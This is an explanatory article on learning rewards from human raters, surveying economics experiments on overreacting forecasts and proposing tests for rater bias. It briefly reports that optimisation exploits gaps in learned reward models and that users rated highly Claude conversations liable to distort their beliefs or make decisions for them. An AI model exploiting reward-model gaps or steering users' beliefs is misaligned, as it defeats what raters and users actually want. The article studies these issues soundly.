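# Reward learning from human raters whose predictions systematically overreact

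## How a reward is learned from people's judgments

Reward learning gives an AI system a goal without anyone having to write the goal down. People called raters judge behaviour by giving comparisons, marks, corrections or demonstrations. Engineers then fit a numerical score, the reward, to those judgments and train the system to earn a high score. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn language models that only continued a text into assistants that answer questions.

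Many of these judgments depend on forecasts. For example, a rater usually approves a piece of advice before anyone has followed it. Experiments and surveys show that people often overreact to recent news when they make forecasts, but standard models of reward learning assume that raters have correct expectations and make only random errors. Nobody appears to have measured raters' overreaction and then trained a reward on their judgments. The evidence therefore comes from separate literatures on forecasting and reward learning, and the links between them are partly inferred.

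### A cold room

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the vocabulary with a thermostat. The room is at 65°F and should be at 70°F. The thermostat gets a reward of 1 for each period in which the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. Its policy, the rule it follows, is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off at 70°F or above. The transition model describes how the temperature changes when the heater is on or off. Lambert doesn't specify the size of these changes, so suppose the room gains two degrees per period with the heater on and loses two with it off.

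Over five periods this policy takes the room through 67, 69, 71, 69 and 71 degrees. The first is too cold and the other four earn 1 each, for a total of 4. If there is a one in ten chance that the heater is broken and the room never warms, the expected future value of lighting it now is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. If the heater works, waiting one period before lighting it takes the room through 63, 65, 67, 69 and 71 degrees. Only the last two periods are comfortable, so the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

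The reward represents only what the householder wants, while the value also depends on what the householder believes about boilers. If the boiler gives the householder a fright, both values change, but the householder still wants a warm room just as much.

### From comparisons to a trained system

Somebody wrote the thermostat's reward by hand, but that is hard to do for a goal like "do a backflip". *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to learn the reward from people's judgments instead. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. For each pair they picked the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare, which took three to five seconds on average. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict rewards that added up to a higher total for the clips people preferred.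 Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the predicted reward, and the new behaviour supplied new clips to compare.

With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. The researchers also taught a hopping robot to do backflips using about 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in under an hour. Collecting comparisons throughout training was important. When they were all collected at the start, the system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the volleys never ended.

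For language models, as Lambert describes it, the procedure has three steps. Developers first train a model on examples until it answers questions in the right format. They then collect preferences between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally the language model generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of 2022, set the pattern, with 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want and hard optimisation finds its gaps. (The strength of that penalty often goes by the name beta. It has nothing to do with the beta below.)

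### The standard model of the rater

To get from choices to numbers, engineers need a rule that connects them. The usual one is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which a rater chooses better options more often, though not always:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (value A − value B)))

Beta sets how reliably the rater picks the better option. Suppose a rater compares two proposals for the cold room, heating now (value 3.6) and waiting one period (value 1.8). When beta is 1, the chance that the rater chooses heating now is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.8)), or about 86%. When beta is 0, the rater chooses each proposal half the time, and when it is 3, the rater almost never picks the worse one. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

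Fitting a reward means using the rule in reverse, to infer values from choices. If 86 raters in 100 choose to heat now, the gap in value that best explains their choices is about 1.8. Only gaps can be recovered, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. A larger beta also can't be distinguished from a larger reward using the choices alone. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out that rescaling the reward has the same effect as changing the temperature, which is the inverse of beta, and they ignore the temperature for most purposes.

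Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an older method that infers what someone wants from how they act, fits the same notation. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a formalism that treats demonstrations, corrections and comparisons alike as choices from a set of options. The probability of choosing option a is then exp(beta × value a), divided by the sum of the same expression over every option in the set. With two options, this is the formula above. A householder who lights the heater at 65°F has in effect preferred 3.6 to 1.8, so an observer learns the same thing from this act as from a comparison. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) also connects the two methods, since both are used to infer a hidden reward, but preference learning uses comparisons instead of a human policy.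 Comparisons have a practical advantage because people can judge behaviour they could never demonstrate, such as the gait of a robot that has many joints and a body nothing like a human's.

### Where a forecast enters

The choice rule does not specify how to value a clip. Christiano and colleagues used the simplest method, which is to add up the reward inside the clip. Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge this way. They give the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes the crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within its clip, so the simple sum favours the clip that stops just before the crash. Most people would choose the other clip, which they can do only by considering what happens after the clips end. When Knox and colleagues collected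 real preferences in a small grid world, they found that a different model predicted people's choices better than the simple sum did. It scored each clip by its distance from the best possible decisions, and so took account of where the clip ended.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a chess rater who cares only about winning but will still often prefer the clip in which the opponent's queen is captured, because the rater expects a win to follow. The paper also cites the 2017 robot experiments, in which the learned reward came to anticipate later reward. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the labels in the 1,400-label runs behind that remark came from a program that compared the reward inside the clips and made no forecasts. The racing game Enduro, from the same set of experiments, is better evidence. Human raters tended to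 reward any progress towards passing other cars, and the resulting system outperformed one trained by a standard algorithm on the game's own score. A forecast inside a rating can therefore help if the forecast is good.

Raters can judge some things just by looking, such as whether a sum is right or whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g, as the prompt required. Other ratings require a prediction, because whether a piece of advice, a business plan or a half-finished software project is good depends on what happens next.

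In RLHF for language models, the rater's forecast of an answer's consequences is easy to overlook because the formal set-up doesn't include it. Lambert notes that the prompts come from a fixed dataset and that one prompt with one answer makes a complete episode, with no transition to a next state. The consequences of advice fall outside the episode, so whatever the rater expects of them ends up in the single score for the text. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much an immediate rating can differ from a later judgment. Users of the assistant Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a marked potential to distort their beliefs or make value-laden decisions for them. Elsewhere in the data, some people who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it. The high ratings may reflect poor forecasting or, as Sharma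 and colleagues acknowledge, simply a wish to defer.

### Random and systematic error

Once ratings depend on forecasts, the learner has to assume something about how good the forecasts are, usually that they are correct apart from noise. Lindner (2023), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, observes that most methods assume people are "noisily rational" and unbiased. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, but that is noise too. A later rule counts the value of the states at the start and end of a clip. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) states that this rule assumes the rater knows the environment's true transition dynamics.

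Marklund and Van Roy show how a learner can infer the wrong reward when the rater misunderstands the environment. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly. The rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers the clip in which it goes left. A learner that knows the true grid and assumes the rater does too can explain this preference only by a large reward on the left, where there is nothing. Marklund and Van Roy propose modeling the rater's own estimate of what will happen after the clip. They also find it odd to require correct beliefs of raters, since one reason to build AI systems is to help people with decisions they cannot make well alone.

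The boiler example shows why the kind of error matters. Suppose the boiler failed last night, and an accurate reading of the evidence would raise the chance that it is dead from 10 to 30 in 100. Heating now is then worth 2.8 and waiting 1.4, so with beta at 1, 80 raters in 100 should choose to heat now. If half of the raters put the chance at 20 in 100 and the other half at 40, each rater is wrong by a considerable amount, but 80 in 100 still choose to heat now. Larger random errors would push the choices towards an even split, which the fit would account for with a lower beta. The order of the options stays the same as long as such errors are balanced between too high and too low and affect the options alike.

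If every rater instead puts the chance at 50 percent, the values shrink to 2 and 1, and the share choosing to heat now drops to 73 percent. An engineer who assumes these forecasts are correct can only explain the drop by a smaller reward, and concludes that a comfortable period is worth 0.71 to these people instead of 1. More ratings would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. Shrinking every reward by the same factor would do no harm, because it is equivalent to lowering beta. The error does harm when raters weigh warmth, which depends on the forecast, against something that does not, such as the price of fuel.

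These raters overreact to news, changing their forecasts more than the evidence warrants. Here the forecast moved 40 points when it should have moved 20, and the same habit would make the raters too hopeful after good news.

### What people still rate

Developers now use other signals alongside human ratings. In mathematics and similar fields, a program can often check the answer, and Lambert, in the November 2026 edition, says most current innovation is in training on such automatic checks. AI judges now make many of the comparisons that people used to make. An early example was Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers against written principles. Developers now also have AI judges score answers against criteria written for each prompt. Price is a large part of the appeal. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs a dollar or more and an AI preference less than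 a cent.

Sharma and colleagues nevertheless write that human feedback "continues to play a central role" in the later stages of training, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers rely heavily on RLHF but disclose little about how they do it. Nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models. Some research favours sending the hard cases to people and the bulk to machines. But for systems well beyond human ability, Google DeepMind plans to use AI as well as people for oversight, according to Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

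Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI data is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data is the reverse. Overreaction that raters share is an exception, because it biases the human data. It may also matter more as automatic checks spread, because the judgments that programs can take over are mostly those that need no forecast. Many of the remaining judgments are about style and also need little forecasting, but others are about how good a piece of advice or a plan is, which no program can check when the assistant gives it.

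## When people's forecasts overreact and when they underreact

The boiler example assumes that householders overreact. It is hard to tell from everyday forecasts whether real people do the same. When an analyst gets a company's profits wrong, outsiders don't know exactly what information the analyst had or how accurate a forecast could have been. Some economists avoid this problem by generating a series of numbers themselves and paying people to predict it.

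### An experiment with random numbers

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, ran a large experiment of this kind, mostly with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant saw 40 past values of a series on a chart. Then, for 40 rounds, the participant forecast future values and saw the next one appear. The series followed a simple rule:

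next value = average + rho × (current value − average) + random shock

Rho is the persistence of the series, the share of the current deviation from average that carries over to the next period. The best forecast is always the average when rho is 0, because each value is independent of the last, and it is the latest value when rho is 1, because deviations don't fade. The average was 0 and the shocks had a standard deviation of 20, but participants knew only that the process was stable and random.

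The baseline version had 207 participants, with about 30 at each of six levels of rho. They earned $1.80 for taking part, plus a bonus that grew with accuracy. The best possible forecasts would have scored about 2,800 points, and the average participant scored 2,004.

The researchers measured the reaction to news by estimating how much the forecast for the next period rose when the latest value was one unit higher. For a correct forecaster, this number equals rho. The second column below lists the estimates from an earlier version of the paper (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2021), and the last two columns apply them to a latest value of 40.

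| True rho | Rho implied by the forecasts | Correct forecast after a 40 | Typical forecast after a 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 8 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 16 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 24 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 32 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 40 | 40 |

Participants noticed how persistent their series was but adjusted for it only about half as much as they should have, so they overreacted most when the latest value was least useful for predicting later ones.

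The 40 values participants had seen were enough for a standard statistical method to come close to the correct forecasts. Training didn't help participants much. The researchers repeated the test with 204 MIT undergraduates in electrical engineering and computer science, and told about half of them the form of the rule, but not its numbers. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues report in their *Internet Appendix* that when the true rho was 0.2, the forecasts implied a rho of 0.65 among students who were told the form and 0.56 among the others. The difference was not statistically significant. In a later test, 419 online participants made 40 rounds of forecasts for high pay and 40 for low pay. Higher pay had no detectable effect on their overreaction or their scores.

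Other groups also forecast five or ten periods ahead, and they overreacted more the further ahead they forecast. If rho is 0.6 and the latest value is 40, the correct forecast is 24 for the next period but only about 0.2 for ten periods ahead, because almost all of the deviation will have faded by then. Participants' forecasts, even at these distances, were still well away from the average, toward the latest value.

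### Why the latest value counts for too much

The past values stayed on the screen, so participants had no need to remember them. Afrouzi and colleagues suggest that the latest value comes to mind without effort, while using the older ones takes work. In their model, a person takes the latest value as a first guess at the long-run average of the series and then corrects the guess with older data, but stops when more effort no longer seems worthwhile. The forecast for h periods ahead is then:

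forecast = rho^h × latest value + (1 − rho^h) × believed average

As a simplification, suppose the true average is 0 and people always believe it is half the latest value. For the next period, their forecasts would imply a rho of 0.5 when the true rho is 0, 0.6 when it is 0.2, 0.8 when it is 0.6, and 1 when it is 1. These numbers are close to the table. (In the full model the weight on the latest value is not fixed, because people work harder on the average when the forecast depends on it more.)

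The formula also shows why it matters how far ahead people forecast. With rho at 0.6, the latest value should hardly affect a forecast ten periods ahead, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the believed average. A person who has just seen a 40 and believes the average is 20 will forecast about 20, when the right answer is close to 0.

To test this account, the researchers tried to draw attention away from the latest value. In the baseline condition, forecasts for the next period were too high by 0.15 for each extra unit in the latest value. Drawing a red line across the chart at zero, the true average, reduced this error by 0.12. Having participants click on the value from ten periods earlier before making each forecast removed essentially all of it.

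Another result fits this account less well. In a later experiment, the researchers told some participants that the long-run average was zero. If people overreact because they are unsure of the average, this should have nearly stopped them from overreacting to the latest value. It reduced an error of 0.33 per unit by only about 0.1, and even that reduction was no longer statistically significant after allowing for differences between individuals. Perhaps people easily ignore a fact in the instructions while looking at a chart.

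### Diagnostic expectations

The best-known formula for overreaction builds on a 1972 proposal by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people judge how likely something is partly by how representative it is. A trait is representative of a group if it is much more common there than elsewhere, even if it is rare in both.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, give the example of a doctor whose patient tests positive for a rare disease. Sick people are far more common among those who test positive than in the general population, so the doctor thinks of sickness at once and overestimates its probability. In their model, the weight a person gives to each possibility is:

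weight = true probability × (true probability ÷ probability without the news)^theta

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights turns them into probabilities. Suppose 1% of all people have the disease, and 10% of those who test positive have it. With theta at 1, the weight for "sick" after a positive test is 0.10 × (0.10 ÷ 0.01) = 1, and the weight for "healthy" is 0.90 × (0.90 ÷ 0.99), or about 0.82. The doctor therefore puts the chance of illness at 1 ÷ 1.82, or about 55%. With theta at 0, the doctor's estimate is 10%, which is correct.

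For a number with bell-shaped uncertainty, where the news shifts the curve without changing its width, the same distortion gives a simple rule:

forecast = correct forecast + theta × (correct forecast − correct forecast before the news)

Suppose a series with an average of 0 and a rho of 0.6 rises from 10 to 40. The correct forecast for the next period is 0.6 × 40 = 24. When the series was at 10, the correct forecast for that same period was 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 = 3.6. The news justifies a revision of 20.4, but someone with a theta of 0.5 revises by half as much again, or 30.6, and forecasts 34.2. The raters in the boiler example, who raised the chance of a dead boiler by 40 points when 20 were warranted, had a theta of 1.

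Bordalo and colleagues estimated theta for stock analysts, using their forecasts of companies' earnings growth from 1981 to 2015. Analysts expected earnings at the tenth of companies with the highest forecasts to grow by about 39% a year, but actual growth was about 11%. Shares in these companies returned 3% over the following year, compared with 15% for the tenth with the lowest forecasts. The theta that best matched the analysts' errors was 0.90, about the same as in an earlier study of credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay. Analysts overreacted to news that had built up over about three years, so overreaction isn't always a response to the latest event. They were also too optimistic about the tenth with the lowest forecasts, an error that isn't overreaction and that earlier researchers usually blamed on analysts' incentives.

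Professional forecasters of the economy overreact less. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) used two surveys with around 40 forecasters each, covering 22 series such as economic growth, inflation and interest rates. Theta averaged about 0.5, so forecasters reacted to news about 50% more than they should have. Afrouzi and colleagues estimated a theta of 0.34 for the participants who forecast random numbers. Nobody appears to have estimated theta for people who rate AI systems, so the range from 0.34 to 0.90 is only a rough guide to what it might be.

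### Rival explanations

Models other than diagnostic expectations can also describe people who react too much. Under simple extrapolation, a person forecasts by adding part of the latest change to the latest value, whatever the true persistence of the series. People might instead forecast sensibly but believe rho is higher than it is. The table shows what each explanation predicts when a series with an average of 0 has just risen from 10 to 40.

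| Explanation | Next period, rho = 0 | Next period, rho = 0.6 | Ten periods ahead, rho = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Diagnostic expectations, theta = 0.5 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| Extrapolation of half the latest change | 55 | 55 | no clear prediction |
| Overestimated rho (0.45 for 0, 0.85 for 0.6) | 18 | 34 | 8 |
| Latest value as guide to the average (weight of one half) | 20 | 32 | 20 |

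Diagnostic expectations predict no overreaction when rho = 0. News about such a series should not change the forecast, so there is no correct revision to exaggerate, however large theta is. Yet participants in Afrouzi and colleagues' study raised their forecasts by 0.45 for each extra unit in the latest value. Simple extrapolation fails for the opposite reason, because its fixed rule implies more overreaction to random series than people show. Participants didn't chase trends either, since the weight on the latest change was slightly negative (−0.07) when the researchers fitted the extrapolation rule.

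The researchers' own model fits much better. They fitted it to the next-period forecasts, so a good match there is expected, but it also closely predicted the ten-period forecasts, which they had not used. The diagnostic model's typical error in the implied rho rose from about 0.26 for the next period to about 0.55 for ten periods ahead.

*Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction* (Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo, 2025; revised July 2026) tested three explanations against each other: diagnostic expectations, overestimated persistence, and overconfidence (here, trusting one's private information too much). The experiment gave 124 students at the University of Osaka the exact rule behind a series, including the average (75) and rho (either 0 or 0.6). Students had to answer questions about the rule correctly before starting. In each round, half of the students also received a private hint: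 the current value plus random noise.

All four groups of students overreacted. Without hints, their forecasts implied a rho of 0.64 when the true value was 0, and 0.76 when it was 0.6. With hints, the figures were 0.54 and 0.68, although 0.68 is not clearly different from 0.6. Diagnostic expectations cannot explain the overreaction at a rho of 0, and overconfidence cannot explain it in students who had no private information. Overestimated persistence is the most general remaining explanation. Among the students with hints who overreacted, Duffy and colleagues attribute 80% of cases at least partly to overestimated persistence and 13% to overconfidence alone.

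These percentages don't show how much diagnostic expectations contribute when rho is 0.6, because the classification left them out. The 13% also understates the role of overconfidence. When rho is 0, a person who overestimates rho should still use the hint correctly, but 26 students with hints overreacted in this case too, and 18 of them gave the hint too much weight.

The Osaka students' forecasts implied a long-run average between 74 and 75, almost exactly right. This need not contradict Afrouzi and colleagues, who attribute overreaction to a mistaken idea of the average. People might overreact because they think a high value will last, or because it raises their idea of the average. Either way, they expect too slow a return to 75 in the next period, and over many rounds the errors after high and low values cancel out. Forecasts for the distant future do distinguish the two explanations.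 If people only overestimated rho, their overreaction should fade with distance, but Afrouzi and colleagues found that it grew. Duffy and colleagues asked only for the current and next values, so their experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

### When people underreact

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer argue that overreaction should be central to finance and macroeconomics. But a large body of laboratory research on how people update probabilities found that they usually adjust them too little.

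Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, show how people can overreact to some evidence and underreact to other evidence. They noticed that earlier experiments of the standard type had hardly ever used weak evidence. In their own basic experiment, 500 people started with even odds between two possibilities and received one clue, which came in 16 strengths. A clue of strength 60%, for example, should move a person from 50% to 60%. People reacted too much to clues weaker than 60% and too little to clues stronger than about 67%. The fitted point where overreaction gave way to underreaction was 64%.

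The researchers' explanation is that people perceive the strength of evidence only roughly, so their impressions drift towards a middling strength. Their fitted formula is:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

A clue's strength here is the logarithm of the odds it justifies. By this formula, a clue that justifies a forecast of 51% moves people to about 52%, as if it were twice as strong, while one that justifies 90% moves them only to about 83%. People with more practice at the task overreacted and underreacted less.

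Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 share index, where traders have a lot of money at stake. When the outcome was far off and each day's news carried little information about it, the probabilities implied by prices moved too much. For the options, they moved too little in roughly the last two weeks, when the news was more informative. Market prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so this evidence is less direct than the experiment.

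This fits the results with random numbers fairly well. People overreacted when the latest value was weak evidence about the one they were forecasting, either because rho was low or because the forecast was for a distant value. But participants reacted about correctly when rho was 1 and the latest value was as informative as it could be, whereas the results of Augenblick and colleagues would suggest underreaction there.

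Real forecasters sometimes underreact too. Bordalo and colleagues found that individual economic forecasters reacted too little to news about unemployment and short-term interest rates, and they acknowledge that their model cannot explain the result for interest rates. Both series change slowly, but that alone does not explain the underreaction, because forecasters overreacted to news about corporate bond yields, which also change slowly. Afrouzi and colleagues found that analysts forecasting company sales one quarter ahead underreacted for most firms, though less so where sales growth was less persistent.

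The direction of the error can also change over time. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020) found in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* that after the main shocks behind booms and recessions, expectations move too little at first and overshoot later. They conclude that information reaches people unevenly, and that people then extrapolate too far from what they learn.

Uneven information also explains why a group's average forecast can underreact when its members overreact. Suppose sales rise by 10, and each forecaster sees this rise mixed with enough private noise that they should raise their forecast by only half of the rise they see. Forecasters with a theta of 0.5 raise it by three quarters. The noise cancels out across a large group, so the average forecast rises by 7.5. Each member overreacts to their own information, but the average underreacts because the group's combined information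 would justify a rise close to 10.

In the surveys Bordalo and colleagues studied, the average forecast tended to underreact for 17 of the 22 series, with strong statistical support for 9. Individual forecasters tended to overreact for 14, with strong support for 8. Duffy and colleagues found the same contrast in an experiment where students had private hints: individuals overreacted, but the median forecast underreacted. The median also overreacted when everyone had the same information. Raters who read the same answer from an AI system usually do have the same information, so averaging their ratings may not remove the overreaction.

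### What to expect of a rater

In general, people probably overreact to weak evidence about the outcome they are forecasting, and react about correctly or too little to strong evidence. The same news can be strong evidence about one outcome and weak evidence about another. For example, a failed test is strong evidence that a program has a bug today, but weak evidence about whether the project will succeed in a year. A rater might therefore underreact to the failure when judging the program and be too pessimistic about the project.

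These findings may not apply to raters, because the forecasters in these studies predicted numbers or probabilities, while a rater reads a text or watches behaviour and may never put the forecast into words. Raters may also do worse than the participants in the experiments, who saw the outcome after every round and still overreacted. Someone who rates advice rarely learns how it turned out, and so gets little of the practice that Augenblick and colleagues found reduced errors.

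The middle column of the table below describes what researchers measured, except in the last row. The examples in the right-hand column are extrapolations that nobody appears to have tested.

| Condition | What forecasters did | Rating task where the same might happen (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|
| The latest result is mostly chance | Overreacted (Afrouzi and colleagues; Duffy and colleagues) | Judging a coding assistant after one lucky or unlucky run |
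| The latest change is permanent | Neither (Afrouzi and colleagues) | Judging a plan after a permanent rise in its costs |
| The outcome is far off | Overreacted, and more than for near outcomes (Afrouzi and colleagues) | Rating a business plan after its first month of sales |
| There is one weak clue | Overreacted (Augenblick and colleagues) | Marking down medical advice because of a spelling mistake |
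| There is one strong clue | Underreacted (Augenblick and colleagues) | Marking a program down too little after a test shows that it fails |
| Each person has different information | Individuals mostly overreacted and the average mostly underreacted (Bordalo and colleagues; Duffy and colleagues) | Pooling ratings from people who each tried a different part of a product |
| Everyone has the same information | Individuals and the median overreacted (Duffy and colleagues) | Pooling ratings from people who read the same answer |
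| No forecast is needed | Neither, by definition | Checking that every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g |

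## How to test whether raters overreact

A developer who suspects that raters overreact must test whether raters' forecasts move too far after news and whether those forecasts affect their ratings. Overreaction would do no harm if raters ignored their forecasts when judging. Economists have a standard test for overreaction in forecasts, and two recent experiments examine whether raters' forecasts change their feedback.

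### Two forecasts and an outcome

The developer first has to ask raters for numerical forecasts. Suppose the developer has the sales records of shops that followed an AI system's business plan, and already knows how each record continues. The rater sees all but the last month of a record and forecasts sales for some later month. The rater then sees the last month and forecasts the same later month again. This gives two quantities:

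revision = second forecast − first forecast

error = outcome − second forecast

With many such records, the developer can fit a straight line:

error = a + b × revision

If raters use the news correctly, the revision should not help predict the error, and the slope b is 0. If they overreact, b is negative, because outcomes tend to fall short of predictions after upward revisions and exceed them after downward ones. Underreaction makes b positive. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko introduced this regression in 2015 for the average forecast of a group. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues also ran it on individuals' forecasts in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2018), an earlier version of their study of economic forecasters.

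The raters in the boiler example raised the chance of a dead boiler from 10% to 50% when the right figure was 30%. If a dead boiler counts as 100 and a working one as 0, their average error is 30 − 50 = −20 after a revision of 40. Raters who exaggerate all news by the same proportion have a slope of −0.5, which means half of each revision is unwarranted.

For a series with persistence rho, Bordalo and colleagues show that diagnostic expectations imply:

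b = −theta × (1 + theta) / ((1 + theta)^2 + theta^2 × rho^2)

When theta is 1 and rho is 0.5, the slope is −2 / 4.25, or −0.47. It is a little weaker than −0.5 because the first forecast was distorted too. That forecast exaggerated the previous piece of news, and the exaggeration drops out when the rater revises. Part of the revision therefore has nothing to do with the latest news, which is why the last term appears in the formula. (In the boiler example, the first forecast was correct.)

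For individual professional forecasters, the slope was −0.71 for spending by US state and local governments, −0.26 for nominal economic growth and +0.33 for unemployment.

Some raters are always too optimistic, and this can hide overreaction. An optimistic rater keeps revising predictions downwards but still ends up too high, so negative revisions occur alongside negative errors, which raises the slope. The developer can correct for this by fitting a separate intercept (a) for each rater. When Bordalo and colleagues made the equivalent correction, the number of series with a negative slope rose from 14 to 17 out of 20.

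A single slope can also mislead when the true relationship is curved. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) plots errors against revisions for forecasts of company revenue. For small and moderate revisions, the error rose with the revision, a sign of underreaction, but large revisions followed a different pattern. Plotting the data before fitting a line helps reveal such curves.

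### Why noise looks like overreaction

A more serious problem is that raters who enter a number after a few seconds' thought will be imprecise. Suppose a rater's honest second forecast is 110, but the rater enters 115. The slip raises the revision by 5 and lowers the error by 5. Random slips therefore produce a negative slope even if the rater reacts to news perfectly.

Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, work out the slope for a forecaster who is correct apart from noise:

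b = −noise variance × (1 − phi) / variance of the observed revisions

Phi is the correlation between the noise in the first forecast and the noise in the second. Suppose the warranted revisions have a variance of 1 and each forecast contains independent noise with a variance of 0.25, so phi is 0. Each observed revision includes the noise from both forecasts, so the observed revisions have a variance of 1.5. The slope is then −0.25 / 1.5, or −0.17, about the same as for a noiseless rater with a theta of 0.2.

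Even professionals' forecasts are noisy enough for measurement error to matter. Juodis and Kučinskas studied forecasts of US inflation, where the individual slopes were between −0.32 and −0.36. They calculated that measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points could produce these slopes without any overreaction. They separately estimated the total noise in the forecasts at 0.7 to 1.0 points. They conclude that the evidence of overreaction still holds, because measurement error is probably only part of the noise. But if all the noise were measurement error, and independent from one quarter to the next, it could explain the whole slope at three of the four forecast distances.

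Some of the professionals' noise probably comes from private information. A careful forecaster discounts such information in advance, so this noise doesn't bias the slope. Raters who all read the same record have little private information, so more of their noise is likely to bias the slope.

Noise also tends to grow as people forecast further ahead. *Noise in Expectations* (de Silva and Thesmar, 2024) found this among stock analysts and showed that it can reverse the sign of the slope for long-range forecasts, whether people overreact or underreact. A test of long-term business advice would be especially prone to this problem.

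If all the raters saw the same records, the developer can average their forecasts before running the regression. With 25 raters, the noise variance in the example shrinks from 0.25 to 0.01 and the false slope from −0.17 to about −0.01. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a mood that all the raters share. If the raters had different information, averaging would also hide real overreaction, as it does with professional forecasters.

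### A series with known surprises

A cleaner test has raters forecast an artificial series, generated by the same kind of rule as in the experiments with random numbers. The developer then knows the surprise in each new value, which is the value minus what raters should have expected, and can regress the forecast error on the surprise instead of on the revision. Random mistakes in a forecast don't change the surprise, so they add noise without biasing the slope. *Measuring Under- and Overreaction in Expectation Formation* (Kučinskas and Peters, 2024) presents a general method that likewise measures how forecast errors respond to shocks.

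Suppose a shop has average sales of 100 and a rho of 0.5. Sales were 100 last month and are 120 this month, a surprise of 20. The correct forecast for next month is 110, but a rater with a theta of 1 forecasts 120. That forecast is 10 too high on average, so the slope is −10 / 20 = −0.5. For forecasts one period ahead, diagnostic expectations imply a slope of −theta × rho.

The table compares the two regressions for several hypothetical raters when rho is 0.5. The noise variance is the variance of the noise in each forecast, on a scale where the warranted revisions have a variance of 1.

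| Rater | Noise variance | Slope on revision | Slope on surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct on average | 0.25 | −0.17 | 0 |
| Correct on average | 1 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Theta of 0.5 | 0 | −0.32 | −0.25 |
| Theta of 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.36 | −0.25 |
| Theta of 1 | 0 | −0.47 | −0.50 |
| Makes 80% of the warranted revision | 0.25 | −0.08 | +0.10 |

A very noisy but unbiased rater looks the same on the revision measure as one with a theta of 0.5. The rater in the last row underreacts, but noise makes that rater's slope on the revision negative.

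The developer should use series with different values of rho, including 0. At 0, participants in Afrouzi and colleagues' experiments overreacted most, but diagnostic expectations predict no overreaction. With only persistent series, the developer would learn little about the cause of any overreaction.

The experiment by Duffy and colleagues is a good model. In each of 40 periods, students forecast both the current value, before seeing it, and the next one. They forecast most values twice, which gives a revision (the change between the two forecasts) as well as a surprise. Raters should know the rule behind the series, as the students did. The developer, who also knows the rule, can compare each forecast with the correct forecast instead of the outcome. This removes the effect of luck, so the test needs fewer forecasts.

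However, a sales chart is not much like an essay or a plan. The developer can make the series more familiar, for example by presenting it as a coding assistant's weekly test scores, but raters might still react differently to their usual material. It would help to also run the first test on real records, with averaged forecasts. If both tests pointed to overreaction, noise would be an unlikely explanation, and the result would be less likely to depend on the artificial task.

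### Whether beliefs change feedback

Even clear evidence that raters' forecasts overreact would not show whether those forecasts affect their ratings. Researchers had long assumed that people's beliefs about how an environment works affect their feedback. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 211 participants, reported in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*.

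Participants helped plan routes for Elfie, an elf who had to cross a 6-by-12 grid of tiles to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. On firm ground, the best route could run beside the holes. On slippery ground, where an elf on a tile next to a hole had a one in three chance of sliding towards it, the best route kept away from the holes.

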